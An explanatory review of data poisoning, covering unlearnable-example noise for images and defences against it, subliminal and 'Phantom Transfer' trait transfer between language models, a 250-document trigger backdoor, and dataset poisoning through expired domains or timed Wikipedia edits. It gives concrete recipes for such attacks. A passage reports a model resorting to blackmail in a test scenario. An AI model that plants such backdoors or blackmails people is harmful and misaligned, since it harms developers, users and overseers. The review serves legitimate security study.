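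An attacker who alters the whole training set has seen all of it, so only someone who holds part of the set, such as Peter with his own photographs, faces the problem of missing data. Huang, Ma and colleagues tested this case by computing class-wise noise on ImageNet and adding it to the CIFAR-10 classes that looked most similar. Accuracy fell to around 10% on three architectures. They also protected the photographs of 50 people using a surrogate and photographs of 100 people from a different face collection. A network trained on the result recognised clean photographs of those 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for the 10,525 people whose photographs were unaltered.

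### Noise made without any network

In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for a property that existing attacks shared. They trained a linear classifier on the perturbations alone, each labelled with the class of its image. The classifier fitted at least 91.5% of the labels for every attack, but only 49.9% when trained on clean images. The perturbations were therefore almost linearly separable, meaning that flat boundaries could divide most of them by class.

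The team then produced noise with this property directly:

1. Choose a different corner of a high-dimensional cube for each class.
2. For each image, draw a random point near its class's corner.
3. Turn each coordinate of the point into a patch of 8 by 8 equal pixels, which gives a coarse mosaic the size of the image.
4. Scale the mosaic down to a typical change of 6 out of 255 and add it to the image.

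Poisons can be made without a surrogate, using only the image size, the labels and the number of classes. Generating them takes less than three seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with about an hour for error-minimising noise. These poisons need patches, because without them the victim's random crops and flips kept accuracy high.

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, used a different rule. They fill the first two rows and columns of the noise with random values, then slide a window of 3 by 3 pixels across it. Each new value z_t is a weighted sum of the other eight in the window:

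$$z_t=\beta_1z_{t-1}+\beta_2z_{t-2}+\dots+\beta_8z_{t-8}$$

Each class has its own weights β for each colour, so the noise follows one rule per class, though it looks different on every image. A filter that computes the right-hand side minus z_t returns zero wherever the rule holds. Convolutional networks are built from small sliding filters of this kind, so they learn the rule easily. The same ten sets of weights worked on three data sets, lowering a ResNet-18's accuracy from 93.6% to 11.8% on CIFAR-10, from 96.4% to 6.8% on photographs of house numbers, and from 83.7% to 11.7% on STL-10, a collection of larger images.

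The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images when the attacker altered every training image. The first two attacks used a ResNet-18 as the surrogate.

| Victim | No poisons | Error-minimising | Adversarial examples | Synthetic | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 or VGG-19 | 91–92% | 29.0% | 11.0% | 28.3% | 12.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 94–95% | 19.9% | 6.3% | 13.5% | 11.8% |
| DenseNet | 95% | 20.3% | 7.2% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

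The first two attacks change each pixel by at most 8, while the other two limit the overall length of the perturbation, so small differences between columns mean little. When the perturbations had equal length, autoregressive noise held the accuracy of a vision transformer, an architecture very different from ResNet-18, to 19.7%, compared with about 41% for both kinds of surrogate-made noise.

### How noise displaces content

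A network can learn the noise instead of the faces. For example, suppose it has to tell Peter from Maria using two features. The content feature c is 0.2 on Peter's photographs and −0.2 on Maria's. The noise feature n is 4 on Peter's altered photographs, −4 on Maria's, and 0 on clean ones. Although the noise is faint, n is large because a filter that matches the noise pattern adds it up over the whole image. The network's score is w_c·c + w_n·n, and a positive score means Peter.

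With the usual logistic loss and a step size of 1, each training step raises a weight by the size of its feature times the probability the network gives to the wrong name. Suppose the weights start at w_c = −0.2 and w_n = 0, which gives the wrong name a probability of 51%. After one step,

$$w_c=-0.2+0.51\times0.2\approx-0.098,\qquad w_n=0.51\times4=2.04$$

Peter's altered photographs now score about 8.1, and the probability of the wrong name is only 0.03%, so the next step changes w_c by only 0.00006. Because the steps keep shrinking, w_c would need roughly 550,000 more of them to become positive. Until then, the network names every altered photograph correctly and every clean one wrongly. On clean photographs n is 0, so the score depends only on the content weight w_c, which is still negative. Without the noise, w_c would be positive after two steps and the network would name everyone correctly.

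A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the labels in training but is missing or misleading later. Deep networks have many features, and they may learn some of the images' content along with the shortcut. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) froze the feature extractors of poisoned networks and fitted new last layers to 5,000 clean images. The best accuracy was 70.0% for networks poisoned with adversarial examples, 58.7% for autoregressive noise and 43.3% for synthetic noise, compared with 36.0% for an extractor with random parameters. A network that fails on clean images may therefore still have learned useful features from the poisoned ones.

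### Which networks learn the shortcut?

Linear separability is enough for a successful attack, but the 2023 paper also found that it isn't necessary. A linear classifier fitted only 39.6% of the labels of autoregressive noise, compared with 53.9% for clean images.

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* that the effect of this noise depends on the victim's architecture. It lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 94.5% to 17.4%, but that of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, only from 80.7% to 73.3%. It did not affect a two-layer fully connected network. An attacker without a surrogate must therefore still guess what kind of pattern the victim learns easily, though for most image classifiers that guess is likely to be right.

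The same paper argues that linear shortcuts can't be the full explanation, since linear classifiers trained on poisoned images keep more than 30% accuracy while deep networks can fall to 10%. It proposes that successful noise reduces the mutual information between a network's features for clean and altered images (how much one reveals about the other). Across the attacks tested, this reduction had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the loss of accuracy. Adding a mutual information penalty to error-minimising noise lowered the victim's accuracy from 24.2% to 15.6%.

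### How much of the data must the attacker alter?

The targeted attacks on networks trained from scratch usually altered 1% of CIFAR-10 or less, but noise meant to lower accuracy has to be added to almost all the training images. In the table, "clean part alone" is the accuracy of a network trained only on the images the attacker did not alter.

| Share of images altered | Synthetic noise | Clean part alone | Autoregressive noise | Clean part alone |
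|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.5% | – | 11.8% | – |
| 95% | – | – | 62.7% | 75.0% |
| 90% | 85.7% | 82.6% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 86.5% | 83.3% | 87.9% |
| 50% | 92.9% | 92.4% | – | – |

Leaving a tenth of the images clean raised accuracy under synthetic noise from 13.5% to 85.7%. Adding error-minimising noise to 40% of the images lowered accuracy only from 95.0% to 93.1%. This result may still satisfy a photographer, because the altered pictures add little to what the victim learns from the clean ones, but it is a failure for an attacker who wants to ruin the company's service.

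The share of images poisoned within each class matters more than the share poisoned across the whole data set. When Yu and colleagues altered every image of one CIFAR-10 class, accuracy fell to 2.7% on that class and stayed at 94.7% on the others. In the face collection that Huang, Ma and colleagues had used, adding synthetic noise to every photograph of 50 people, under 0.5% of the identities, reduced recognition of those people to 13.6%. Adversarial examples reduced it to 8%, but the surrogate used to make them had already been trained on the collection.

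Peter could therefore hide from the company's system if he controlled every photograph of himself in its training data. A few clean pictures posted by his friends would probably undo the effect. The attack is also weaker against systems that compare the features of two photographs instead of choosing from a list of names. Huang, Ma and colleagues found that such a system still verified the 50 protected people well, because its feature extractor had learned from thousands of others.

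### Why one chosen photograph is harder

An attacker who wants to lower the victim's accuracy supplies both the images and a pattern added to them, and knows how people will label those images. Any network that can detect the pattern lowers its training loss by using it. Accuracy then falls on clean test images because they lack the pattern. The attacker never has to know how the victim represents images.

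The attacker adds nothing to Maria's photograph, so a targeted attack still depends on how the victim's network represents her. The company's other photographs influence that representation, so a surrogate trained on different data can represent her differently.

### Countermeasures

Adversarial training greatly weakens the effect of most of this noise. In tests by Zhu, Miao and colleagues, adversarial training with a limit of 8 gave about 84.5% accuracy on data with either error-minimising or autoregressive noise, compared with 85.1% on clean data. However, adversarial training itself lowers accuracy considerably, since ordinary training on clean data gave 94.5%.

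Attackers have adapted to adversarial training. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) minimises the loss of an adversarially trained surrogate instead of an ordinary one. In the 2026 tests, victims trained on its noise reached 39.5% accuracy with a limit of 4 and 86.0% with a limit of 8. Zhu, Miao and colleagues' own noise, also made with a surrogate, kept accuracy to 70.6% at a limit of 8. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 74.5% accuracy under adversarial training, 21.5% below training on the original images. If that baseline used ordinary training, part of the gap is the accuracy that adversarial training normally loses.

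Simple augmentations that cut out or blend parts of images barely help restore accuracy. Stronger distortions work better, and JPEG compression brought accuracy back above 80% for all the attacks in the 2026 tests. UEraser, an older defence, distorts each image in several random ways and, early in training, keeps the version with the highest loss. In *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) found that UEraser restored accuracy to between 84% and 90% for six attacks.

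Their own defence uses gradient steps against a surrogate to choose among up to 18 distortions. With a surrogate trained on data with error-minimising noise, it recovered 80.0% accuracy on that noise but only 22.1% on autoregressive noise. On NTGA, another attack made with a surrogate, training the defence's surrogate on NTGA noise instead raised the recovered accuracy from 55.0% to 85.9%. Defenders who tune their methods on a surrogate can therefore face a transfer problem too.

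Many companies already have a partial defence because they start from a pretrained network. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, fine-tuned all the layers of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.1% with clean training data, 61.8% with error-minimising noise and 54.2% with synthetic noise. Randomly initialised networks reached only 16.4% and 13.5% with the same two kinds of noise. In the two-feature example, pretraining amounts to starting with a positive content weight.

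Li and colleagues restored the attack's strength by bringing back a surrogate, this time pretrained. Their method, BAIT, computes a noise pattern for each class that causes images of other classes to be classified as that class, so the noise overrides the content. This lowered accuracy to 14.4%. Computing error-minimising noise with a pretrained surrogate had little effect, leaving accuracy at 59.8%, so most of the improvement probably comes from BAIT's new objective. The surrogate's data did not have to match the victim's closely. Noise computed on CIFAR-10 kept accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes down to 24.2%, even though the victim had been pretrained on 100 other ImageNet classes. However, very heavy JPEG compression raised accuracy under BAIT to 68.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 74.0% for clean images compressed the same way.

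## Can poisoned data carry over between language models?

A language model learns from text by predicting each token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Poisoning text therefore differs from poisoning images in two ways. First, an attacker can raise a pixel's value from 120 to 121 but can't make such a small change to the token "ship", so the change a gradient suggests may not match any token. Second, text needs no separate label that a person could check. The next token is the answer the model learns, so whoever writes a document also chooses those answers.

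Some attackers write poisons by hand, as documents that show the behaviour they want, and need no surrogate. Others have a language model generate the text, or use a surrogate to optimise it or select it from existing data. For these attacks to work, the victim model has to respond to the text much as the attacker's model did.

### Poisons made with a surrogate

*Winter Soldier* (2025) applies gradient matching to language models. The attacker chooses a secret prompt and response, then looks for other text that would push a pretrained model's parameters in the same direction as training on the secret pair. As in STAB, the attack on code models, the attacker uses gradient steps to adjust probabilities over possible tokens, then draws tokens from them.

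Drawing the final tokens adds an error that image poisons don't have. An equal mixture of two tokens may produce exactly the right gradient, but the attacker has to publish one of them, which may not produce that gradient alone.

Selecting existing examples avoids this problem. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) uses a surrogate classifier to choose which texts to add a trigger to. Selections made with BERT, RoBERTa or DistilBERT, three related transformer networks, worked well on all three. Selections made with an LSTM, an older kind of network, were generally less effective against transformers, especially on film reviews.

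In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), the surrogate instead predicts how well a set of poisons will work once a model has trained on it. An optimiser that searches for the highest prediction tends to find sets whose effect the surrogate overestimates. StingRay had a similar problem when its poisons worked on the surrogate but not on the victim. To correct these overestimates, *Pick Your Poison* trains models on some of the chosen sets, measures how well the poisons work, and retrains the surrogate on the results.

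Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* that the effects of selecting training data transfer between model families. They start with preference data, in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected response. They measure how much an instruction, such as "answer in Spanish", would shift a teacher model towards the preferred response, and keep the examples with the largest shift. A student model trained on those examples then answers in Spanish, although the original data contains no Spanish.

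Their explanation assumes that a model's log-probabilities are approximately products of two vectors:

$$\log \Pr[r\mid s,p]\approx\langle\psi(p,r),\,\phi(s)\rangle$$

Here p is a prompt, r a response and s an instruction. The vector ψ describes the training example and φ describes the instruction. Almost any example is slightly correlated, positively or negatively, with the behaviour the attacker wants. Suppose that behaviour is responding in Spanish, and each example pushes the model 0.01 towards or away from it. In 10,000 random examples the pushes mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 1. If the attacker selects 10,000 examples that all push towards Spanish, the total is 100. The selection also works on another model if most of the pushes keep their sign in that model.

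### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can pass on a trait to another model through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the best-known version, researchers instruct a teacher model to love an animal and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student never receives the instruction, but when asked for its favourite animal, it often names the teacher's.

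The effect can be very strong. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favored cats. One student was trained with LoRA, a common method that freezes the model and trains a small add-on to its weights. It named the cat 87% of the time. A student with all its parameters trained on the same lists named the cat only 3% of the time.

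In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded from similar results that the effect depends on LoRA, but they used one learning rate for add-ons of every size. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each size, the smallest add-ons transferred the trait best, and full fine-tuning on 500,000 lists also transferred it strongly.

Nief and colleagues also found that a trait passed from teacher to student can mostly disappear when the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) used in training is absent, which is a more lasting problem for an attacker. They trained a student on data from a wolf-loving teacher, with the model's default system prompt in place. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with that prompt, but in only 12.9% when the prompt was empty. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

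### Why the starting network matters

Cloud and colleagues also argued on theoretical grounds that if the teacher and student start from the same parameters, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves it in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises this argument.

The calculation is short for a student that copies the teacher's token scores. Let f_θ(x) be the scores that a network with parameters θ computes for text x, and let both networks start at θ₀. To acquire the trait, the teacher moves a small distance Δ in the direction that lowers a loss for the trait, such as the loss on "owl" as the favourite animal. Its scores on a list of numbers then shift by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the parameters. The student takes a gradient step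 of size η to reduce the squared difference between its scores and the teacher's:

$$\Delta_{\text{student}}=\eta J^{\top}\big(f_{\theta_0+\Delta}(x)-f_{\theta_0}(x)\big)\approx\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$$

The overlap between the two movements is

$$\Delta^{\top}\Delta_{\text{student}}\approx\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0$$

A square is never negative, so the student's step can't go against the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. If the teacher's change affects the number scores at all, a small enough step makes the student like owls slightly more.

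A student with different starting parameters has its own matrix J′ and its own direction Δ′ for liking owls. Even if its scores on the numbers initially match those of the untrained teacher, the effect on its trait is about η(J′Δ′)·(JΔ). This is a dot product of two different vectors, so it can be positive or negative.

For example, suppose a network has two parameters and one score for numbers. The score's derivatives are (1, 2), and the owl preference's derivatives are (1, 3). The teacher moves by (0.1, 0.3), which raises its number score by 0.7. With a step size of 0.1, a student that starts from the same parameters moves by (0.07, 0.14), and its owl preference rises by 0.07 + 3 × 0.14 = 0.49. If another student's number score has derivatives (2, −1), it moves by (0.14, −0.07) to match the same shift, and its owl preference falls by 0.07.

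The argument covers one small training step by a student that sees the teacher's scores. In the usual experiment, the student sees only tokens sampled from the teacher and trains for many steps. The teacher's trait also often comes from an instruction, which doesn't change its parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) handles this case by treating the instruction as a fixed shift in the teacher's internal activations, which the student learns to reproduce. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about shared weights by comparing the teacher to a random network. A student can recover the trait from the unusual patterns in the numbers only if it has the same internal structures that produced them.

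### Number data in other networks

Several attempts to pass traits between different models through numbers have failed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* tested whether a preference for cats, dogs or tigers would transfer between Qwen and OLMo, an open model family, in both directions. Qwen students with an OLMo teacher named the dog as their favourite 5.2% of the time, down from 10.1% before training. The largest rise in the six tests was from 11.9% to 13.2%. Transfer is unreliable even when the teacher and student are the same model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and none for a more complex target such as the claim that AI is superior to humans.

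Tang and colleagues looked for weaker effects by doing many more training runs, using small models whose pretraining they could compare. The table shows the percentage of students that, after training, assigned the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did. The gains are medians among those students only. For Pythia, "different data" means the same text in a different order, while for OLMo it means a different collection of text.

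| Teacher and student | Pythia, students above all controls | Pythia, median gain | OLMo, students above all controls | OLMo, median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Same random start, different data | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Different random start, same data | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

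Transfer between different networks is therefore possible but much weaker. The OLMo results are also among the few that separate the effect of the pretraining data from that of the starting parameters. Changing only the random starting parameters lowered the median gain from 9.6 to 3.4 points. Changing the pretraining text as well lowered it slightly further, to 2.5 points.

The theoretical argument applies only to the first row. It concerns the student's parameters at the start of fine-tuning, and by then two networks that began pretraining with the same random parameters no longer match.

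The results come from models of 160 million and 1 billion parameters, and the strongest transfer between Pythia models often followed training long enough to damage the student's language ability. Part of the transfer may also have a simpler cause than the theory suggests. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers, drawing each number as often as the teacher had used it to start a list. Students built from the same model as the teacher still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier teams had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in larger instruction-trained models.

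### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports much stronger transfer between models when the data consists of ordinary answers to instructions. The teachers were Google's Gemma-3-12B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the main students were the same two models plus GPT-4.1 Mini and OLMo-2-13B. The hidden trait was a liking for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom.

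The main measure is how often a student names the target when asked for its favourite religion, leader or country in 50 wordings. Students trained on clean data scored close to zero. The table gives results for students that are different models from the teacher, all trained on data from Gemma-3-12B. The GPT figures come from runs that left out a random tenth of the examples.

| Student | Reagan | Catholicism |
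|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |

Similarity to the teacher does not explain these differences. Gemma-4 comes from the same developer as the teacher but had the lowest rate for Reagan, while Alibaba's Qwen3 had the highest. Each rate is based on one answer to each of 50 questions, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. The gap between 6% and 96% is far too large to be noise.

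Draganov and colleagues say the attack works regardless of the teacher, student or target, but their results include exceptions. GPT-4.1 didn't produce effective data in favour of Stalin. In a test with 30 public figures, the student came to favour many of them more, but by amounts that were hard to predict. In a backdoor version of the attack, mentioning Reagan made students favour Catholicism, but the reverse worked much less well. None of the data filters they tested reliably stopped the attack.

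The attacker in the main tests also supplied the whole fine-tuning set. In another test, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000, so success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. An outsider who controls only a small part of a company's data would probably achieve much less.

### Why ordinary text carries over

The most likely reason poisoned data can carry over between models is that the answers contain faint associations that aren't specific to one model. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, the first report of the effect, gives the example of a model with a hidden bias toward the UK that compared winter to a grey tweed cloak. Any model trained on enough English text may associate tweed with Britain, whereas a link between owls and the number 482 may exist only in the network that produced it.

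The student models' mistakes fit this explanation. Some trained on pro-Stalin data named Lenin as their favourite leader, and some trained on pro-Catholic data chose Eastern Orthodoxy. This suggests that the text conveyed a general area of meaning more reliably than a specific name.

In the comments on that post, a reader gave Claude Opus 4.5 a description of the method and 1,000 examples from each data set, leaving out the most obvious ones. The model identified the UK and New York, guessed Russia for Stalin, and failed on Catholicism and Reagan. So the associations are sometimes recognisable, but this was a single informal test with one or two attempts per target.

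Shah, Chooi and colleagues tested the difference between text and numbers more systematically in *Covert Influence Between Language Models*, using 19 animals. They scored each example by how strongly it activated a model's internal direction for liking the animal. Ordinary text examples with high scores produced stronger transfer. For numbers, the scores did not predict transfer, although the trait still passed to the student when it was the same model as the teacher. They then selected data for a smaller Qwen model using a different score, based on how much the teacher's instruction raised the probability of each example. This selection strengthened transfer through text but produced none through numbers.

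This also fits the account by Aden-Ali and colleagues, in which many small pushes add up. An association such as the one between tweed and Britain probably pushes different models in the same direction. A number pattern pushes copies of the teacher in one direction but pushes other models in nearly random directions, so most of those pushes cancel.

Draganov and colleagues think common associations may be a mechanism but consider the question open. In their follow-up, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, they point out that removing the recognisable examples did not stop the attack. They also generated data by adding a pro-target direction to the teacher's activations. The resulting text openly favoured the target, yet most students trained on it named the target or something similar less than 20% of the time. This data should have worked better if obvious associations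 were enough.

In *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, Conmy (2026) questions whether the filters in *Phantom Transfer* caught indirect references, such as a mention of fish and chips that hints at London. His experiments show that transfer through ordinary text depends on both the trait and the student. Gemma-4-31B resorts to blackmail in almost every run of one test scenario. After training on Gemma's answers to general prompts, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super resorted to blackmail in 26% of runs, up from about 5%, but a Qwen base model stayed at 0–1%. In another test, a small Llama model learned from a Qwen teacher to deny documented facts about politically sensitive events in China. It denied them 35% of the time, up from about 1%, even though Conmy had removed the few training examples that a classifier linked to China.

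*Beyond Owls* (2026) shows that ordinary text does not always carry a trait to a different model. In one test, a teacher model that had learned to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy answered unrelated instructions. Training on those answers made a student built on the same model better at counting letters. A Nemotron student reached only 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although training Nemotron directly on the task raised its accuracy to 80.9%. A liking for Britain can affect the choice of words in an answer about winter, but skill at counting letters probably leaves no trace that a different model could learn from.

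None of these tests measures how much less effective the attack is when the two models share no pretraining data. Gemma, GPT, Llama and Qwen come from different companies, but all learned from large amounts of public text, and nobody has measured how much of that text they share.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

An attacker who can write the wanted behaviour directly into the training data doesn't need another model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared in its input. Each poison sample consisted of the opening of a genuine document, then the phrase, then a run of random tokens.

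The team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and double that amount of text. They repeated every set-up with 100, 250 and 500 poisons, using three random seeds for each number, which made 72 models in all.

The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant clearly worse output. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and about 20 times that share of the smallest model's, but the attack worked about equally well on both.

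This attack needs no surrogate because ordinary training teaches the behaviour. The model learns to predict the text that comes next, and in the poisoned examples, random tokens follow the trigger. The attacker therefore doesn't have to know the victim's parameters, features or other data. Image noise made without a surrogate works in a similar way, by giving the network an easy pattern to learn.

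The rare trigger also explains why more clean data barely weakens the attack. Gibberish follows the trigger in every document that contains it, however many other documents the collection has. Clean data does weaken an attack that teaches a general preference. If 40% of the examples favour Catholicism and the rest are neutral, the neutral ones teach the model to answer neutrally in the same situations. A reader of Draganov and colleagues' follow-up offered this explanation for why their attack depends on the share of poisoned examples.

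Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other simple backdoors, whose success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to teach it to switch from English to German after a trigger, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. However, further pretraining on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned examples had been distributed.

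The figure of 250 documents applies to a very simple goal, which is to make the model produce gibberish when its input contains a trigger. Producing gibberish requires no new skill or judgement, and someone still has to put the trigger into the input. Random tokens are also conspicuous, so a filter might remove the poisoned documents before training. The team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many documents an attacker would need for a subtler behaviour, or for one that has to appear without a trigger.

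## How large is the risk to deployed models?

Poisoned data can't change a model that has finished training. The face-recognition company's system keeps the same parameters while it identifies people in new photographs, so an altered picture that Peter uploads today has no effect on today's model. The picture matters only if the company later uses it to retrain or fine-tune the model or to train a successor, or if the model keeps learning while in use.

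*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports that makers of image generators often continue training an existing model on newly collected data because training from scratch is so expensive. The first version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, cost about $600,000 to train, and its developers made several later versions by training earlier ones further.

### Changing a data set after its release

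*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider could get examples into a large public data set. Many image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a domain name expires, anyone who buys it can serve a different picture from the listed address. The team calls this split-view poisoning because the user receives a different picture from the one the maker of the list saw.

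At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in each collection for less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, that is roughly 40,000 images. The team bought some of the domains and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months, it counted more than 800 downloads it could have poisoned.

An attacker who buys domains that host a dataset's images can't change the captions but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack. To test this, researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it to match images with text. The model gave the target image the attacker's chosen label 60% of the time.

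An attacker may not need a surrogate to poison a dataset. Three of the collections link each image address to a named person, and between 3.7% and 6.5% of their images were on expired domains. An attacker who bought a domain that had hosted Peter's photographs could serve a picture of Maria instead, and anyone downloading the collection would receive it labelled as Peter. The attacker would need faint perturbations only if someone checked the pictures.

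Text collections have a similar weakness. Many developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia, which copy the articles in a predictable order. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but an attacker who edits an article just before it is copied can permanently place the change in the snapshot.

Both methods affect only people who download the data after the change. Carlini and colleagues found no sign of a split-view attack in the two collections they checked. In 2023, they knew of no real-world poisoning of a web-scale data set.

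### Receivers that learn in use

Some experimental radio receivers use a neural network to decode signals and retrain it as conditions change. The transmitter regularly sends pilot symbols that the receiver already knows, and the receiver trains on the signals that arrive. In *Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receviers*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) simulated an attacker who interferes with these pilots. The receiver trained on 200 pilot symbols, decoded the next 50,000 symbols, and repeated this for 100 blocks.

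The attacker's surrogate was an ordinary fully connected network trained on signals from a simple artificial channel. The attacker used this surrogate to compute evasion perturbations and added them to the pilot signals. The team tested the poisons on several channels, including COST 2100, a more realistic model of radio conditions, so the surrogate's data came from a different source than the victim's.

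At the strongest signal level reported for this channel, the attack increased the error rate by 2.11 decibels for the DeepSIC receiver and by 0.04 decibels for a receiver based on a ResNet. If these figures are ratios of error rates, they correspond to about 63% and 1% more errors. On the artificial channel that matched the surrogate's data, the increases were 1.40 and 0.68 decibels, respectively. Changing the data source therefore didn't consistently weaken the attack, although the two channels also vary at different speeds.

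A real attacker would probably do worse than in the simulation, which adds a separately chosen disturbance at each of the receiver's four antennas. The attacker in the paper has only one antenna. Its signal would reach all four of the receiver's antennas in proportions set by the surroundings, so the attacker couldn't choose the four disturbances independently.

### From publication to a wrong answer

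An outsider who wants the company's system to identify Maria as Peter has to get past several steps that most experiments skip:

1. **Collection.** The company has to find and download the poisons. Shan and colleagues expect that scrapers will miss a large share of the poisons an attacker publishes.
2. **Filtering.** The company may discard near-duplicates or poor pictures, and resizing or compression may damage a perturbation.
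3. **Labelling.** The staff or software must label the poisons as Peter.
4. **Training settings.** The poisons have to work with settings the attacker doesn't know. When Huang and colleagues changed the victim's learning rate, batch size and augmentation, MetaPoison's success fell somewhat but not drastically.
5. **Transfer.** The poisons must have the intended effect on a network other than the surrogate.

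Suppose an attack needs five poisons and the company collects each with probability one half, independently of the others. All five arrive about 3% of the time. If the attack then transfers 22.5% of the time, the middle of the 20–25% range from the frog test without shared pretraining images, the chance of success is

$$0.5^5\times0.225\approx0.007$$

or 0.7%, even if filtering and labelling cause no losses.

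Now suppose that an attacker has made poisons for 20 different targets, the company collects all of them, and any one success is enough. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-0.225)^{20}\approx0.994$$

The transfer rate is the same in both cases, but the second attacker almost always succeeds.

Both calculations assume independence, which is doubtful. If Peter uploads all five poisons to one account, the company will probably collect either all of them or none. It then has a 50% chance of collecting all five, and the attack succeeds about 11% of the time. Peter can also publish spares, so that the company needs to collect only some of the poisons. If he publishes 20 and the company collects each independently with probability one half, it will collect at least five 99.4% of the time. However, he would have to design the poisons to work in any combination.

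The 20 attacks on different targets are also all against the same victim model, with the same architecture, training data and filters. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time against half of all possible victims and 40% of the time against the other half. The average is still 22.5%, but the chance of at least one success in 20 falls to 82%. If every attack succeeds against some victims and none succeeds against the rest, the chance is only 22.5%, the same as with one target. We can't tell from an average over several victims which of these cases is closest to reality.

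### Attacking without feedback

The attacker can't measure the success rate in advance because the victim model doesn't exist until the company trains it on the poisons. An attacker who can query the system can at least test the current version on Maria's photograph, test again after the next update, and revise the poisons. Without queries, the attacker has to rely on simulated victims.

For example, if 15 of 20 simulated victims identify Maria as Peter, the estimated success rate is 75%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. But the standard error doesn't account for the difference between the attacker's data and the company's, which the attacker can't observe.

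### Which targets are easiest?

An attacker can improve the odds by choosing a vulnerable target. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* predicts vulnerability from the behaviour of clean networks. Its main score is called ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA):

$$\mathrm{EPA}(x_t)=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t\}$$

Here f_{m,n} is the m-th network after n epochs of training, and y_t is the target's true class. The score is the share of these checkpoints that classify the image correctly. For CIFAR-10, the team trained 100 networks for 40 epochs each, which gives 4,000 predictions per image.

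For airplane images, gradient matching succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 with the highest EPA and 94% of the time on the 50 with the lowest. A network's confidence at the end of training is a poor substitute for EPA in predicting whether an attack will succeed. In a test on two groups of airplane images, the final networks gave the right class almost 100% confidence in both groups, but attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the group with higher EPA and 91% of the time on the other.

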